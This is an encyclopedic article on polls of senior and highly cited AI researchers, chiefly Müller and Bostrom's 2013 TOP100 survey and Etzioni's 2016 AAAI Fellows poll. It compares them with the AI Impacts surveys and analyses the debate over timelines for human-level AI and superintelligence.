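# Polls of senior and highly cited AI researchers about the future of AI

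## What is a poll of elite AI researchers, and why hold one?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about when machines will match people at most kinds of work, and some doubt that it will happen at all. No experiment can settle the matter in advance, so several groups have polled researchers. The organisers of such a poll must decide whom to ask. A broad survey invites all recent authors at major AI conferences, or a random share of them, so it includes doctoral students as well as founders of subfields. An elite sample consists of people the organisers chose for their eminence, based on an honour, a high citation count, a long career or fame.

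Two polls of elite researchers are much better known than the rest. In 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom wrote to the 100 most-cited living AI authors (the TOP100), and 29 answered. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni polled the Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and offered the result as a rebuttal to worries about superintelligence.

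Such polls are partly meant to forecast. Müller and Bostrom (2016) wrote in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* that they wanted to know what probability "the best experts" assign to advanced machine intelligence within a given time. Polls also check claims about what experts believe. AI Impacts, a research group that runs the largest series of broad surveys, argues in its *FAQ* that its results refute the common assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about human extinction. A critic can reply that the worried respondents are students, and only a poll of eminent people answers that objection. A handful of worried Fellows is enough to refute the claim that no leading researcher is worried, so even a small poll can do this, though showing what most leading researchers think takes much more evidence.

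### Some polling terms

The sampling frame is the list of people from which a poll's organisers draw their invitees. AI has no register of practitioners, so every organiser has to build a list, and that list limits what the answers can show. For example, a poll of one society's Fellows can show what those Fellows think, but its results may not apply to leading AI researchers in general.

The response rate is the share of those invited who answer. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%. Rates were lower for longer invitation lists, with about 10% expected for lists of more than 20,000 people. A low rate biases the results only if those who answer differ in opinion from those who do not, a problem called non-response bias. If 15% of a group reply and the other 85% hold the same views, the results still represent the group. If the 15% replied because the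 topic alarms them, the results will overstate the group's alarm, and adding more replies from alarmed people will not correct this.

Organisers can reduce this risk and partly check for it. AI Impacts pays its respondents, sends many reminders and keeps the invitation vague about the topic, which in 2023 it described only as the future of AI progress. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which reports the first survey in the series, compared public data on its respondents with data on a random sample of 399 authors who had not replied. The two groups differed little in citation count, gender, country of origin or seniority (years since starting a PhD). This rules out a large bias from those traits, but not a difference in opinion unrelated to them.

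AI Impacts found some response bias in 2023. Researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and as a group they expected machines to overtake people sooner. If everyone invited had responded, the overall forecast would probably have been earlier.

A median forecast is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. If the median date for some event is 2045, half the respondents named that year or earlier, and half named that year or later. Pollsters prefer the median to an average because one person who answers "in a thousand years" barely changes it. But the median doesn't show how much respondents disagree. It could be 2045 whether their answers are close together or spread between 2030 and 2100.

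### Four ways to choose an elite

An honour is the easiest criterion to defend, because a pollster cannot skew a public list that a society drew up for its own reasons. The AAAI, for example, names as Fellows people who have made significant, sustained contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years. This selects for lasting work that colleagues in one society have recognised. It generally leaves out newcomers, since someone who entered AI when the deep-learning boom began around 2012 would ordinarily have had to wait until the early 2020s for the honour. It also misses strong researchers who made their careers in neighbouring societies.

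Ranking researchers by total citations favours older authors and large subfields, although it looks more objective because a database does the counting. A textbook from 1985 had nearly three decades to collect citations before Müller and Bostrom sent out their questionnaire. A large subfield has more authors, who write more papers citing its leading figures, so the best researcher in a small specialty can rank below a middling one in a crowded specialty. A count over the last five years would give a different hundred people, probably younger and with different interests. Researchers also earn citations for useful methods and good literature surveys, which are not obviously signs of foresight.

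A pollster can instead set a minimum career length. Anyone can verify it, and it selects people who have watched the field for a long time, whether or not they became famous. But it sets no standard for the quality of their work, and a researcher can work for forty years and attract few citations. It also excludes people who lost faith in AI during a slump and moved to another field, so the veterans who remain may be more hopeful than their whole generation was.

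The last method is to select people by reputation. The organiser lists the people they consider important, or asks leading people to nominate others. This can reach people whom the other methods miss, such as the head of a company laboratory who publishes little and holds no honours. But outsiders cannot reconstruct the list, and people tend to nominate those they know and agree with. AI Impacts considers it a strength of its own surveys that it writes to every author it can contact at set venues, rather than relying on "less transparent judgments of expertise".

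### The case for asking the eminent, and the doubts

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023, argues that AI researchers are in a good position to make educated guesses about the technology's future because they are familiar with it and its past dynamics. If so, elite researchers should be better qualified because they have more of that familiarity. For example, a researcher who has spent twenty years on machine vision or common-sense reasoning has a sense of which obstacles are hard to overcome.

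Senior researchers also remember more of the field's history. Funding for AI shrank in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, both times after confident promises. Veterans lived through at least one of those episodes, but most conference authors did not. Grace and colleagues report that the median career length among respondents to the 2016 survey was six years, and that 67% said progress had been faster in the second half of their career, a period of about three years for a typical respondent. Someone who began in 1980 would be comparing much longer periods that included failures.

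Broad surveys also dilute the views of leading researchers. A conference paper may list a student on a first project or a specialist from another field who helped once, and a broad survey gives their answers the same weight as those of a person who shaped the discipline. The median career length of the 2016 respondents was six years, so a ten-year cut-off would have removed more than half of them.

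There are also doubts about the value of these polls, which evidence can test. A few dozen answers may not tell us much even about the group that gave them, and people who made their names with older methods may misjudge newer ones. When an elite poll and a broad survey disagree, the reason may be that they asked different questions, not that different people answered. It is also unclear whether eminent researchers think differently from others, since neither citation count nor seniority predicted a respondent's forecast in the 2016 survey. Skill at research may not carry over to prediction either. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research, not AI forecasting, and may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical forces that shape the field. Fellows and highly cited researchers may lack them too.

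### The yardstick: the AI Impacts surveys

We can judge what polling eminent researchers adds only if we know what AI researchers in general expect. The best comparison is the AI Impacts series of surveys, because its organisers have asked almost identical questions four times since 2016.

The main question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term with two meanings in this literature. Müller and Bostrom used it for a machine that can do most professions at least as well as a typical person. Grace and colleagues made this definition stricter. In their version, HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They note that surveys using the weaker definition should give earlier dates, all else being equal.

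In its question, AI Impacts also asked respondents to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They were to consider what is feasible, not what people would adopt, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

Superintelligence is a step beyond HLMI. In Etzioni's poll of the Fellows, it meant an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. A researcher can therefore expect HLMI, in either sense, decades before superintelligence without contradiction.

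| Survey fielded | Whom the organisers invited | Respondents | Response rate | 50% date for HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | Authors at NIPS and ICML | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| June–August 2022 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
| October 2023 | Authors at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and JMLR | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | Authors at the same six venues | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

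NeurIPS (NIPS until 2018) and ICML are leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 the survey's organisers added three more conferences and a journal, JMLR. They published the latest survey only in September 2026, and its figures here come from a Hungarian-language press account, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, which left 1,580 respondents after they removed people invited by mistake. Portfolio gives the 2022 survey's forecast date as 2059, while the paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues gives 2060. The difference is probably due to rounding, since AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* puts the forecast at 36.6 years.

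Each date in the table is the year in which respondents' average probability of HLMI reaches 50%. Müller and Bostrom instead reported the median of their respondents' estimates, which matters when comparing the surveys. In the AI Impacts surveys, half the respondents give the years by which they would put the chance of HLMI at 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half give the chance by each of three set years. The researchers fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, which gives a probability for every future year, and then average the curves. Suppose three people put the chance of HLMI by 2045 at 60%, 55% and 5%. Two of the three put it above 50%, so the median of their individual dates falls before 2045. But the average chance by then is only 40%, so the aggregate date falls later. A minority of firm sceptics can therefore delay the aggregate date more than they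 could delay a median.

The forecast moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The organisers also surveyed authors from more venues in 2023, which might have explained the jump, but Grace and colleagues found that authors from the new venues held much the same opinions as those from the original two. By December 2024 the expected wait had fallen to 18 years, from 45 in 2016.

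Individual answers range very widely, so the polls don't show a consensus. A larger sample makes the average more precise but doesn't reduce the disagreement. Where respondents come from makes a particularly large difference. Grace and colleagues found that in 2016, respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia gave an aggregate forecast of 30 years, while those with one from North America gave 74 years. A significant gap between the regions appeared again in 2022 and 2023. An elite list with many North Americans could therefore produce a late date for reasons unrelated to eminence.

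According to Portfolio, the latest broad survey's organisers think that researchers at the frontier AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. The survey therefore misses some of the people closest to the most advanced systems, and a pollster may have no better way to reach them than to invite them by name.

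## What did the hundred most-cited AI authors say in 2013?

Müller and Bostrom sent the same questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013, and the TOP100 were the last to receive it. They published the answers for each group and for all four combined. Many writers have repeated only the combined figures, which are less useful for learning what eminent researchers think because only 29 of the 170 answers came from the TOP100.

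### How the organisers found the hundred

In May 2013, the two philosophers took a list of the top authors in AI, ranked by citations over all years, from the database Microsoft Academic Search. They replaced authors who had died to keep the list at 100, then searched the web for professional email addresses. The group mostly did technical work and was older than the average academic. Many were based in the United States, which may matter because the AI Impacts surveys later found that forecasts differed by region.

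Each of the hundred received a letter that began "Dear Professor" and cited the recipient's "prominence in the field of artificial intelligence". Müller and Bostrom promised that the form would take only a few minutes, asked people to respond "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided", and sent up to two reminders. They also said the results would go into Bostrom's next book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Researchers who thought such talk silly could guess the project's direction from that title and ignore the email. However, the organisers later pressed a few people who had not replied and found no sign that they expected later dates than those who had.

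### Who else answered

| Group | Members | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | Participants in a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 25% |
| AGI | Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence, Oxford, December 2012 | 111 | 72 | 65% | 42% |
| EETN | Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 15% |
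| TOP100 | The most-cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 17% |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with broad abilities like a person's, rather than skill at one task. In 2012 only a small minority of AI researchers pursued it directly. Attendees of the Oxford conferences belonged to that minority or were interested in its work, and they thought the rest of the field should return to that goal.

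The PT-AI participants were mostly theorists who did no technical work, and many doubted large claims about easy progress. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since its early decades, was one of their keynote speakers. The Greek association admits only published AI researchers, so its members come closest to the ordinary working researchers a broad survey would reach.

Müller had organised the Thessaloniki conference, and he and Bostrom had organised one of the Oxford conferences and hosted the other. So about two thirds of the answers (115 of 170) came from people who had attended a conference that one or both of them ran. Müller and Bostrom acknowledge that these people knew who was asking and that this affected the response rates.

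The 170 responses came from slightly fewer than 170 people, because several people belonged to more than one group and the organisers counted their single reply once for each group. Not all the respondents were AI researchers. When asked for their home discipline, 107 chose computer science, 20 chose philosophy and 14 chose psychology or cognitive science.

### The four questions

The survey used the looser meaning of HLMI, a machine that matches a typical person at most professions. Müller and Bostrom coined the term because words such as "singularity" would have associated the questionnaire with a particular camp. They later conceded that "most professions" is ambiguous. It could mean either most of the occupations on a list or the occupations in which most people work.

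They first asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, partly so that people would think about what HLMI would require before estimating when it would arrive. The groups gave similar answers, except that 46% of the AGI participants chose whole brain emulation (copying the workings of a brain into software), while nobody in the TOP100 did.

For the second question, respondents named the years by which they would put the chance of HLMI at 10%, 50% and 90%, assuming that science continued without major disruption. They could pick any year from 2012 to 5000, or tick "never".

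For the third question, respondents assumed that HLMI would exist at some point. They estimated how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within 30 years after that. Müller and Bostrom call this superintelligence, though the definition in the later poll of AAAI Fellows is stricter. Finally, respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

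### What the TOP100 answered

| | TOP100 (29 answers) | AGI (72) | All four groups (170) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI, median year | 2024 | 2022 | 2022 |
| 50% chance of HLMI, median year | 2050 | 2040 | 2040 |
| 90% chance of HLMI, median year | 2070 | 2065 | 2075 |
| Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI, median | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI, median | 50% | 90% | 75% |
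| Extremely good outcome, mean | 20% | 28% | 24% |
| On balance good, mean | 40% | 25% | 28% |
| More or less neutral, mean | 19% | 12% | 17% |
| On balance bad, mean | 13% | 12% | 13% |
| Extremely bad, mean | 8% | 24% | 18% |

The groups differed most on what happens after HLMI arrives. The TOP100's median estimate of the chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI was 50%, the lowest of any group, while the AGI participants' median was 90%. Someone who gave both TOP100 medians, a 50% chance of HLMI by 2050 and a 50% chance that superintelligence follows within 30 years, would still have to accept at least a 25% chance of superintelligence by 2080, provided the second estimate doesn't depend on when HLMI arrives.

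The most-cited authors expected a less extreme outcome than the AGI participants did. The TOP100 put 28% of their probability on either catastrophe or an extremely good outcome, compared with 52% for the AGI group. They gave less weight to both. Their most popular answer by far was "on balance good".

The Greek researchers were less eminent than the TOP100 but gave similar answers. Their median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was also 2050. They put the chance of superintelligence within 30 years at 55% and the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 6%. Müller and Bostrom describe the two groups as very similar. The match may be luck, since only 26 Greek researchers replied, a response rate of 10%. But it suggests that the AGI participants were the unusual group, and that the TOP100 may have thought like other AI researchers.

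### Why the pooled figures look like the AGI conference

The AGI participants made up only about 20% of those invited but supplied 42% of the answers, mainly because they replied at such a high rate. If every group had responded at the same rate, the Greek association would have supplied nearly half of the answers. The TOP100's share would have stayed at about 17%, so the extra weight of the AGI participants came at the expense of the Greek researchers.

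The medians show the effect. Three of the four groups had a median date of 2048 or later for a 50% chance of HLMI, but the pooled median is 2040, the same as the AGI group's. About half of the AGI participants and somewhat less than half of everyone else named 2040 or earlier, which was enough to put the pooled median there. Similarly, three groups had a median probability of 60% or less for superintelligence within 30 years, but the pooled median is 75%.

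The figure for catastrophe is a mean, so weighting each group's average by its number of answers gives a rough estimate of that group's contribution. The AGI participants account for about 60% of all the probability that the sample assigned to an extremely bad outcome. The average falls to about 12% without them, and to about 7% if the philosophers and theorists of PT-AI are also excluded.

The pooled figures depend heavily on the opinions of the AGI participants, who may or may not be right. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) says they might be too optimistic about timing because optimists are more likely to choose to work on AGI and people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. But it also points out that these researchers work on the problem closest to human-level AI and so probably have the most relevant expertise. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online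 guide to Bostrom's book, compares public predictions made since 2000 and finds that those of AGI researchers resemble the most optimistic half of other AI researchers' predictions. It also cautions that the gap might come from the AGI researchers' better understanding.

### What disappears in the phrase "the experts"

Müller and Bostrom's original paper already blurred the distinction between the TOP100 and the other respondents. They conclude that "the experts" put the probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%, but for the TOP100 alone it was 21%. Their headline date represents the most-cited authors better, because they give a range of 2040 to 2050 for when HLMI becomes as likely as not.

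Later accounts left out more detail. The NZ Herald presented the combined results as the best predictions of the AI research community and correctly mentioned that they included a poll of the most-cited scientists, but a reader would naturally assume that those scientists had given the dates that followed. In *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, a Future of Life Institute article about a talk by Bostrom, Haas (2015) wrote that Bostrom's polls pointed to artificial superintelligence by 2040 or 2050. Those are the dates for a 50% chance of HLMI. Superintelligence was a separate question, and the TOP100 gave it only a 5% chance of arriving within two years of HLMI.

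AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* wrongly lists the pooled medians, 2022, 2040 and 2075, as those of the TOP100. The same error appears in its list of timeline surveys and in the reading guide. The original paper and the results page on the organisers' site, PT-AI, give 2024, 2050 and 2070. Anyone relying on the wrong figures would conclude that the most-cited authors agreed exactly with the sample as a whole.

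Some readers did notice who had answered Bostrom's survey. The blog Slate Star Codex welcomed the first AI Impacts survey partly because, unlike Bostrom's, it "didn't oversample experts at weird futurist conferences". In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2017) put the HLMI question, with the same definition, to 200 authors from two AI conferences and to several hundred readers of a news website. The AI authors' median date for a 50% chance was 2061, and the website readers' was 2039. The earlier survey's pooled date of 2040 was therefore almost the same as that of interested laypeople.

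Luke Muehlhauser (2015), who was studying AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set aside every group in the sample except the TOP100. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, he objected that most existing surveys had polled people who were not AI scientists, were enthusiasts for HLMI, or had not been selected by an objective criterion. He judged that only the TOP100 poll avoided all three faults, and it was the only one whose dates he set out in full. He also wanted someone to repeat it every few years, with a better response rate and perhaps the top 300 authors.

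### Later dates and less alarm, but not dismissal

Both sides used the subgroup when the argument over superintelligence grew heated in 2016. Walsh, who expected most researchers to be more cautious than the survey implied, stressed that only 29 of its 170 respondents were leading experts. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell reported in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that more than half of these 29 TOP100 respondents saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome.

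If more than half of the TOP100 gave the two bad outcomes a combined probability of 15% or more, as Dafoe and Russell report, then concern was widespread. The mean of 21% doesn't show this on its own, because a few very high estimates could have produced it. However, Dafoe and Russell's figure combines "on balance bad" with existential catastrophe, and the TOP100 gave more probability to "on balance bad".

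The TOP100's median dates are later than the AGI participants' at all three levels of probability, by ten years at the 50% level. But the mean dates at that level are almost the same, 2072 for the TOP100 and 2073 for the AGI group. With so few answers, one very distant date could account for this, so the medians are the better guide. The TOP100 gave a later date than the pooled sample at 50% but a date five years earlier at 90%, because the Greek researchers and the PT-AI participants gave much later dates at that level.

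The dates also leave out everyone who ticked "never". Across the four groups, 7 of the 170 answers were "never" at the 50% level and 28 at the 90% level, but the published tables don't show how many of these came from the TOP100. If several did, 2070 is too early to represent the 90% estimates of all 29 TOP100 respondents. About 18% of respondents across all groups agreed that no method would ever contribute to HLMI, and Müller and Bostrom found no significant difference between the groups on this.

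Still, the TOP100 were less sceptical than the conference authors Walsh surveyed in early 2017. Those authors gave median dates of 2035, 2061 and 2109 for a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of human-level machines. The TOP100's medians were about eleven years earlier at 10% and 50%, and nearly forty years earlier at 90%. The comparison is rough, because Walsh estimated his medians from answers chosen from a short list of dates, and the surveys were four years apart. But it provides no evidence that the most eminent researchers dismissed human-level machines while their juniors took them seriously.

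## What did the AAAI Fellows say in 2016, and did they answer the worry about superintelligence?

Etzioni was already arguing with people who worry about superintelligence before he ran his poll. He ran the Allen Institute for AI and had been a AAAI Fellow since 2003. Muehlhauser (2015) posted a list that August called *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks*. It included his own reply to Etzioni, which dealt partly with when advanced AI might arrive.

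Etzioni also complained that Bostrom's main data on the arrival of human-level AI came from opinion surveys. According to Walsh, he and Etzioni both suspected that AI researchers outside the AGI community would be more cautious than Müller and Bostrom's respondents. This was reasonable, since people from the AGI conferences had supplied 42% of the answers. A poll of Fellows would leave most of those people out.

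### One question and four possible answers

In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous survey to 193 of its Fellows on Etzioni's behalf. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the wording of its single question, which opened with Bostrom's name and his definition of superintelligence and then asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty Fellows (41%) replied, compared with 29% of the TOP100.

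| Answer | Period, counted from March 2016 | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | up to 2026 | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 2026 to 2041 | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | after 2041 | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | – | 25% | 20 |

AI Impacts thinks the Fellows picked one of these four answers, but says they may instead have entered a number of years, which Etzioni grouped later. Walsh says the respondents included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning; Edward Feigenbaum, who developed early expert systems; the roboticist Rodney Brooks; and Peter Norvig of Google.

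Some Fellows added comments. *A.I. Experts*, Brown's news story for the website Inverse, quotes one who thought superintelligence would take far longer than 25 years: "Centuries most likely. But not never." Another wrote that AI researchers were competing with millions of years of evolution, and that single-purpose programs cannot cope with a world that doesn't divide neatly into separate problems. A third called Bostrom "a professional scare monger" and was tempted to call him the Donald Trump of AI.

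The last comment points to a weakness in the question. Etzioni named Bostrom, whom he was criticising, in the first line, so some Fellows may have been responding to Bostrom as much as to the question. Müller and Bostrom had kept the wording of their own survey neutral.

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review on 20 September 2016. Walsh cites the article as "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". AI Impacts lists it under a milder headline, that most experts consider AI less of a threat than readers might think. Both headlines are about danger, although Etzioni asked only about timing.

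Journalists repeated the message. Brown told readers that the survey suggested they had little to worry about. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, wrote that Bostrom often made headlines by predicting that readers might live to see superintelligent AI enslave them. It then presented the poll as AI experts' opinion of his predictions.

### The rebuttal as an argument

Etzioni's case against the worry has four premises:

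1. AAAI Fellows are the people who should really know.
2. Most of them put superintelligence more than 25 years away, or say it will never come.
3. An event more than 25 years away is beyond the foreseeable horizon.
4. Experts who place superintelligence beyond that horizon do not see it as a threat.

Etzioni concluded from these premises that few experts believe AI threatens humanity. He never stated the last premise in that form, but his conclusion depends on it, because nothing else connects the answers about dates to danger.

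Dafoe and Russell attacked the argument in MIT Technology Review later that autumn. They thought Etzioni had designed a worse survey than Bostrom's and then misread the results. Most of their objections concern the last two premises, but the first two also need some qualification.

### Are the Fellows the people who should know?

The Fellows have a good claim to expertise. AI Magazine (1990) reported that the first 74 included many of the field's founders, and that AAAI, which then had about 13,000 members, expected to have two or three hundred Fellows once the programme matured. But AAAI could elect people for long service to the profession, or for the number of years they had spent in it, as well as for technical achievement. AAAI says it still considers leadership in scientific organisations when selecting Fellows. It has also elected people for work outside engineering, such as the philosopher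 Daniel Dennett in 1994.

Many of the 2016 Fellows also began their careers in the field's earlier decades. AAAI's yearly lists for 1990 to 2016 name 275 people, not counting 29 others from those years who now appear only on its memorial page. AAAI elected 142 of the 275 by 1995. Since Fellows have usually contributed to the field for at least ten years before election, most of those 142 must have started by the mid-1980s. The lists also name many more people than the 193 who were invited to take part in the poll. Deaths explain some of the difference but probably not all of it, and AI Impacts does not explain how AAAI chose whom to contact.

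From 1992 onwards, AAAI published its reason for electing each Fellow. It mentioned neural networks or neural computation for only four of the 199 Fellows in its yearly lists from then until 2016: Michael Arbib, Richard Sutton, Scott Fahlman and Gerald Tesauro. It cited planning, logic and knowledge representation far more often. Hinton had been a Fellow since 1990, but AAAI did not elect Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the two researchers most often named with him as founders of deep learning, until 2020. Few of the people Etzioni polled had therefore been elected for work on deep learning, the method that was driving progress in 2016.

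This doesn't disqualify them. Many had worked on other kinds of machine learning, and someone who has struggled with common-sense reasoning for thirty years may know better than a neural-network specialist what machines still lack. But there is no obvious reason to treat them as the final authority on where deep learning would lead.

An appeal to the Fellows also cannot settle a dispute among Fellows. AAAI elected Russell in 1997, Etzioni in 2003 and Walsh in 2008. If being a Fellow gives weight to someone's opinion about superintelligence, Russell's opinion should count as much as Etzioni's.

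### What "more than 25 years" can mean

The poll supports the second premise well, at least for the Fellows who replied. Seventy-four of the 80 chose "more than 25 years" or said never. If just 23 of the 113 Fellows who didn't reply shared that view, it would be the majority view among everyone invited.

The most popular answer conveys little because it covers both a Fellow who expected superintelligence in 2042 and the one who thought it would take centuries. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, describes two very different positions that could both fit that answer. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for his optimistic forecasts, expected human-level AI in about 15 years and superintelligence about 15 years later, in the mid-2040s. Brooks objected that people might not learn how to design such a machine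 until long after computers were powerful enough to run it.

The 67.5% of Fellows who answered "in more than 25 years" could have included believers in rapid progress as well as sceptics. Kurzweil, perhaps the best-known believer, would have had to give the same answer if he stuck to his forecast of the mid-2040s, which were nearly thirty years away in March 2016.

The 25-year cut-off is also awkward because, as Müller and Bostrom note, predictions about AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, regardless of when they are made. If some Fellows shared that tendency, small differences in their guesses would have decided which side of the cut-off their answers fell on.

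Walsh criticised the poll for its ambiguous question and coarse answers. Each Fellow had to give one answer without a probability, and might have given the date by which superintelligence was more likely than not or the date by which it was nearly certain. Which of these dates Fellows gave also affects any comparison with the earlier survey.

### Can a danger that far off be ignored?

The phrase "beyond the foreseeable horizon" was Etzioni's own interpretation. The Fellows had only chosen a range of years. Dafoe and Russell asked whether people should ignore catastrophic risks just because most experts think they are more than 25 years away, and pointed out that the same reasoning would justify ignoring the worst risks of climate change.

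In 2019, Russell returned to the point in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, where he imagined astronomers discovering a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on a defence, he argued, because nobody could know in advance how long it would take. In his view, the right time to start worrying depends on both when the problem will arrive and how long a solution will take to prepare.

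Both analogies assume that superintelligence is a known danger, which sceptics dispute. The astronomers in Russell's story know the asteroid is coming and will do harm, and climate scientists can already measure warming. Nobody in 2016 had comparable evidence that superintelligence would arrive or that it would be dangerous. A sceptic could also argue that if the technology is centuries away, researchers today can't know how people will build it, so safety work done now may be useless. That is a better argument than Etzioni's, but it depends on whether early work is useful, and he didn't ask the Fellows about that.

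Dafoe and Russell also warned against confidence that a technology will never work. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and within 24 hours Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that an eminent expert can be wrong about the future of his own field, but it is a single case, picked because the expert was wrong. AI researchers had more often erred in the other direction, by making promises they couldn't keep.

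### Expecting it late and worrying anyway

The argument fails at its last premise. Etzioni asked no question about danger, so the poll contains no direct evidence about whether Fellows saw AI as a threat. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone the question in his subtitle.

He could infer the Fellows' views on danger from their dates only if people who expect superintelligence late don't worry about it. Dafoe and Russell had a counterexample in Russell himself, who had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll and was one of the most prominent scientists warning about the risk. His timeline was much longer than 25 years. *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review of his 2019 book, quotes him as giving "say eighty years", which he thought considerably more conservative than a typical AI researcher's.

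Bostrom was another. He thought the medians in his own survey gave too little weight to late dates, and wrote in *Superintelligence* that his argument did not depend on a big breakthrough being close. He argued that a superintelligent machine might do great harm and that people should start working on the problem well in advance. To refute this, Etzioni would have needed evidence that such a machine would be safe or impossible, or that people could safely prepare later.

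Dafoe and Russell add that Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky all pointed to the risks. As far as Dafoe and Russell know, none of the four claimed superintelligence was imminent. Minsky was in AAAI's first group of Fellows.

Larger surveys show that researchers can expect human-level machines to be decades away and still not rule out disaster. The first AI Impacts survey went out two months after Etzioni's poll, and its respondents gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within about 45 years. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that they also gave roughly a 5% chance to outcomes about as bad as human extinction. AI Impacts highlighted this result but cautioned that respondents might simply be misusing small probabilities.

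Etzioni's inference is much stronger for the 20 Fellows who said "never". Someone who is sure that superintelligence will never exist can't consistently fear it, though they might still fear less capable machines. So the poll is decent evidence that about a quarter of the respondents saw no threat from superintelligence itself. It doesn't show whether the 54 who chose "more than 25 years" saw such a threat.

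Etzioni also argued, independently of the poll, that people who predict doom often forget the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell replied that nuclear engineers who study meltdowns aren't overlooking cheap electricity, and that Bostrom expects enormous benefits if people manage to control AI. Russell later added that nobody would build AI if it had no benefits, and that the benefits won't materialise if people fail to deal with the risks. Etzioni's point is a fair criticism of writers who mention only the dangers, but it doesn't show that the dangers are smaller.

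### Where the reply goes too far

Dafoe and Russell made some loose claims too. To show that Bostrom had asked the right people, they wrote that he "surveyed the top 100 most cited AI researchers" and that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance of a bad outcome. They left out that the TOP100 were one of the survey's four groups and that only 29 of the hundred answered, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people. Müller and Bostrom published only the average probabilities for this question, so checking the 15% claim requires the raw data on their website.

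Etzioni's critics had a point when they suggested that his headline "could just as easily have been" that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. Of the 80 Fellows, 60 gave a date for it, and Etzioni used their answers to calm readers when the same answers could have alarmed them. But "inevitable" overstates the result. The survey had no option for people who were unsure, so a Fellow who thought superintelligence would probably arrive one day, but had plenty of doubt, had to give a date or say "never". The poll didn't measure how confident the 60 Fellows were.

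The reply also calls Etzioni's results "entirely consistent" with Bostrom's, but a survey as vague as Etzioni's can easily be consistent with another. Walsh, who had doubts about both surveys, was more careful. He thought the responses looked similar if Etzioni's question was read as asking about a 90% probability of HLMI, but that the question was too ambiguous and the answers too coarse to support many conclusions.

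Both sides had something at stake. Etzioni ran an AI institute. When FHI, the Oxford institute where Bostrom worked, announced the reply, it called Dafoe one of its research associates. The magazine introduced him only as a political scientist at Yale. Readers might have liked to know about the connection, but it doesn't affect the main objection, which anyone can check by reading Etzioni's question.

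### Etzioni's response

MIT Technology Review printed Etzioni's answer below the reply on 2 November 2016. The answer is short and friendly, and lists three points he thought everyone agreed on.

He began by apologising for quoting the Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that Bostrom had already accepted his emailed apology. He also agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but said that a White House report on AI had eased this concern to some extent.

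He conceded nothing on the substance. He wrote that the key point of his article was that scientists should judge claims about the risk of AI by data, and he maintained that the article had "offered unique data on this topic". Nobody else had polled the Fellows about superintelligence, so the data were new, but they covered only when the Fellows expected it to arrive, not whether they thought it was a risk. Müller and Bostrom had asked about harm three years earlier, and AI Impacts had asked about it that same summer.

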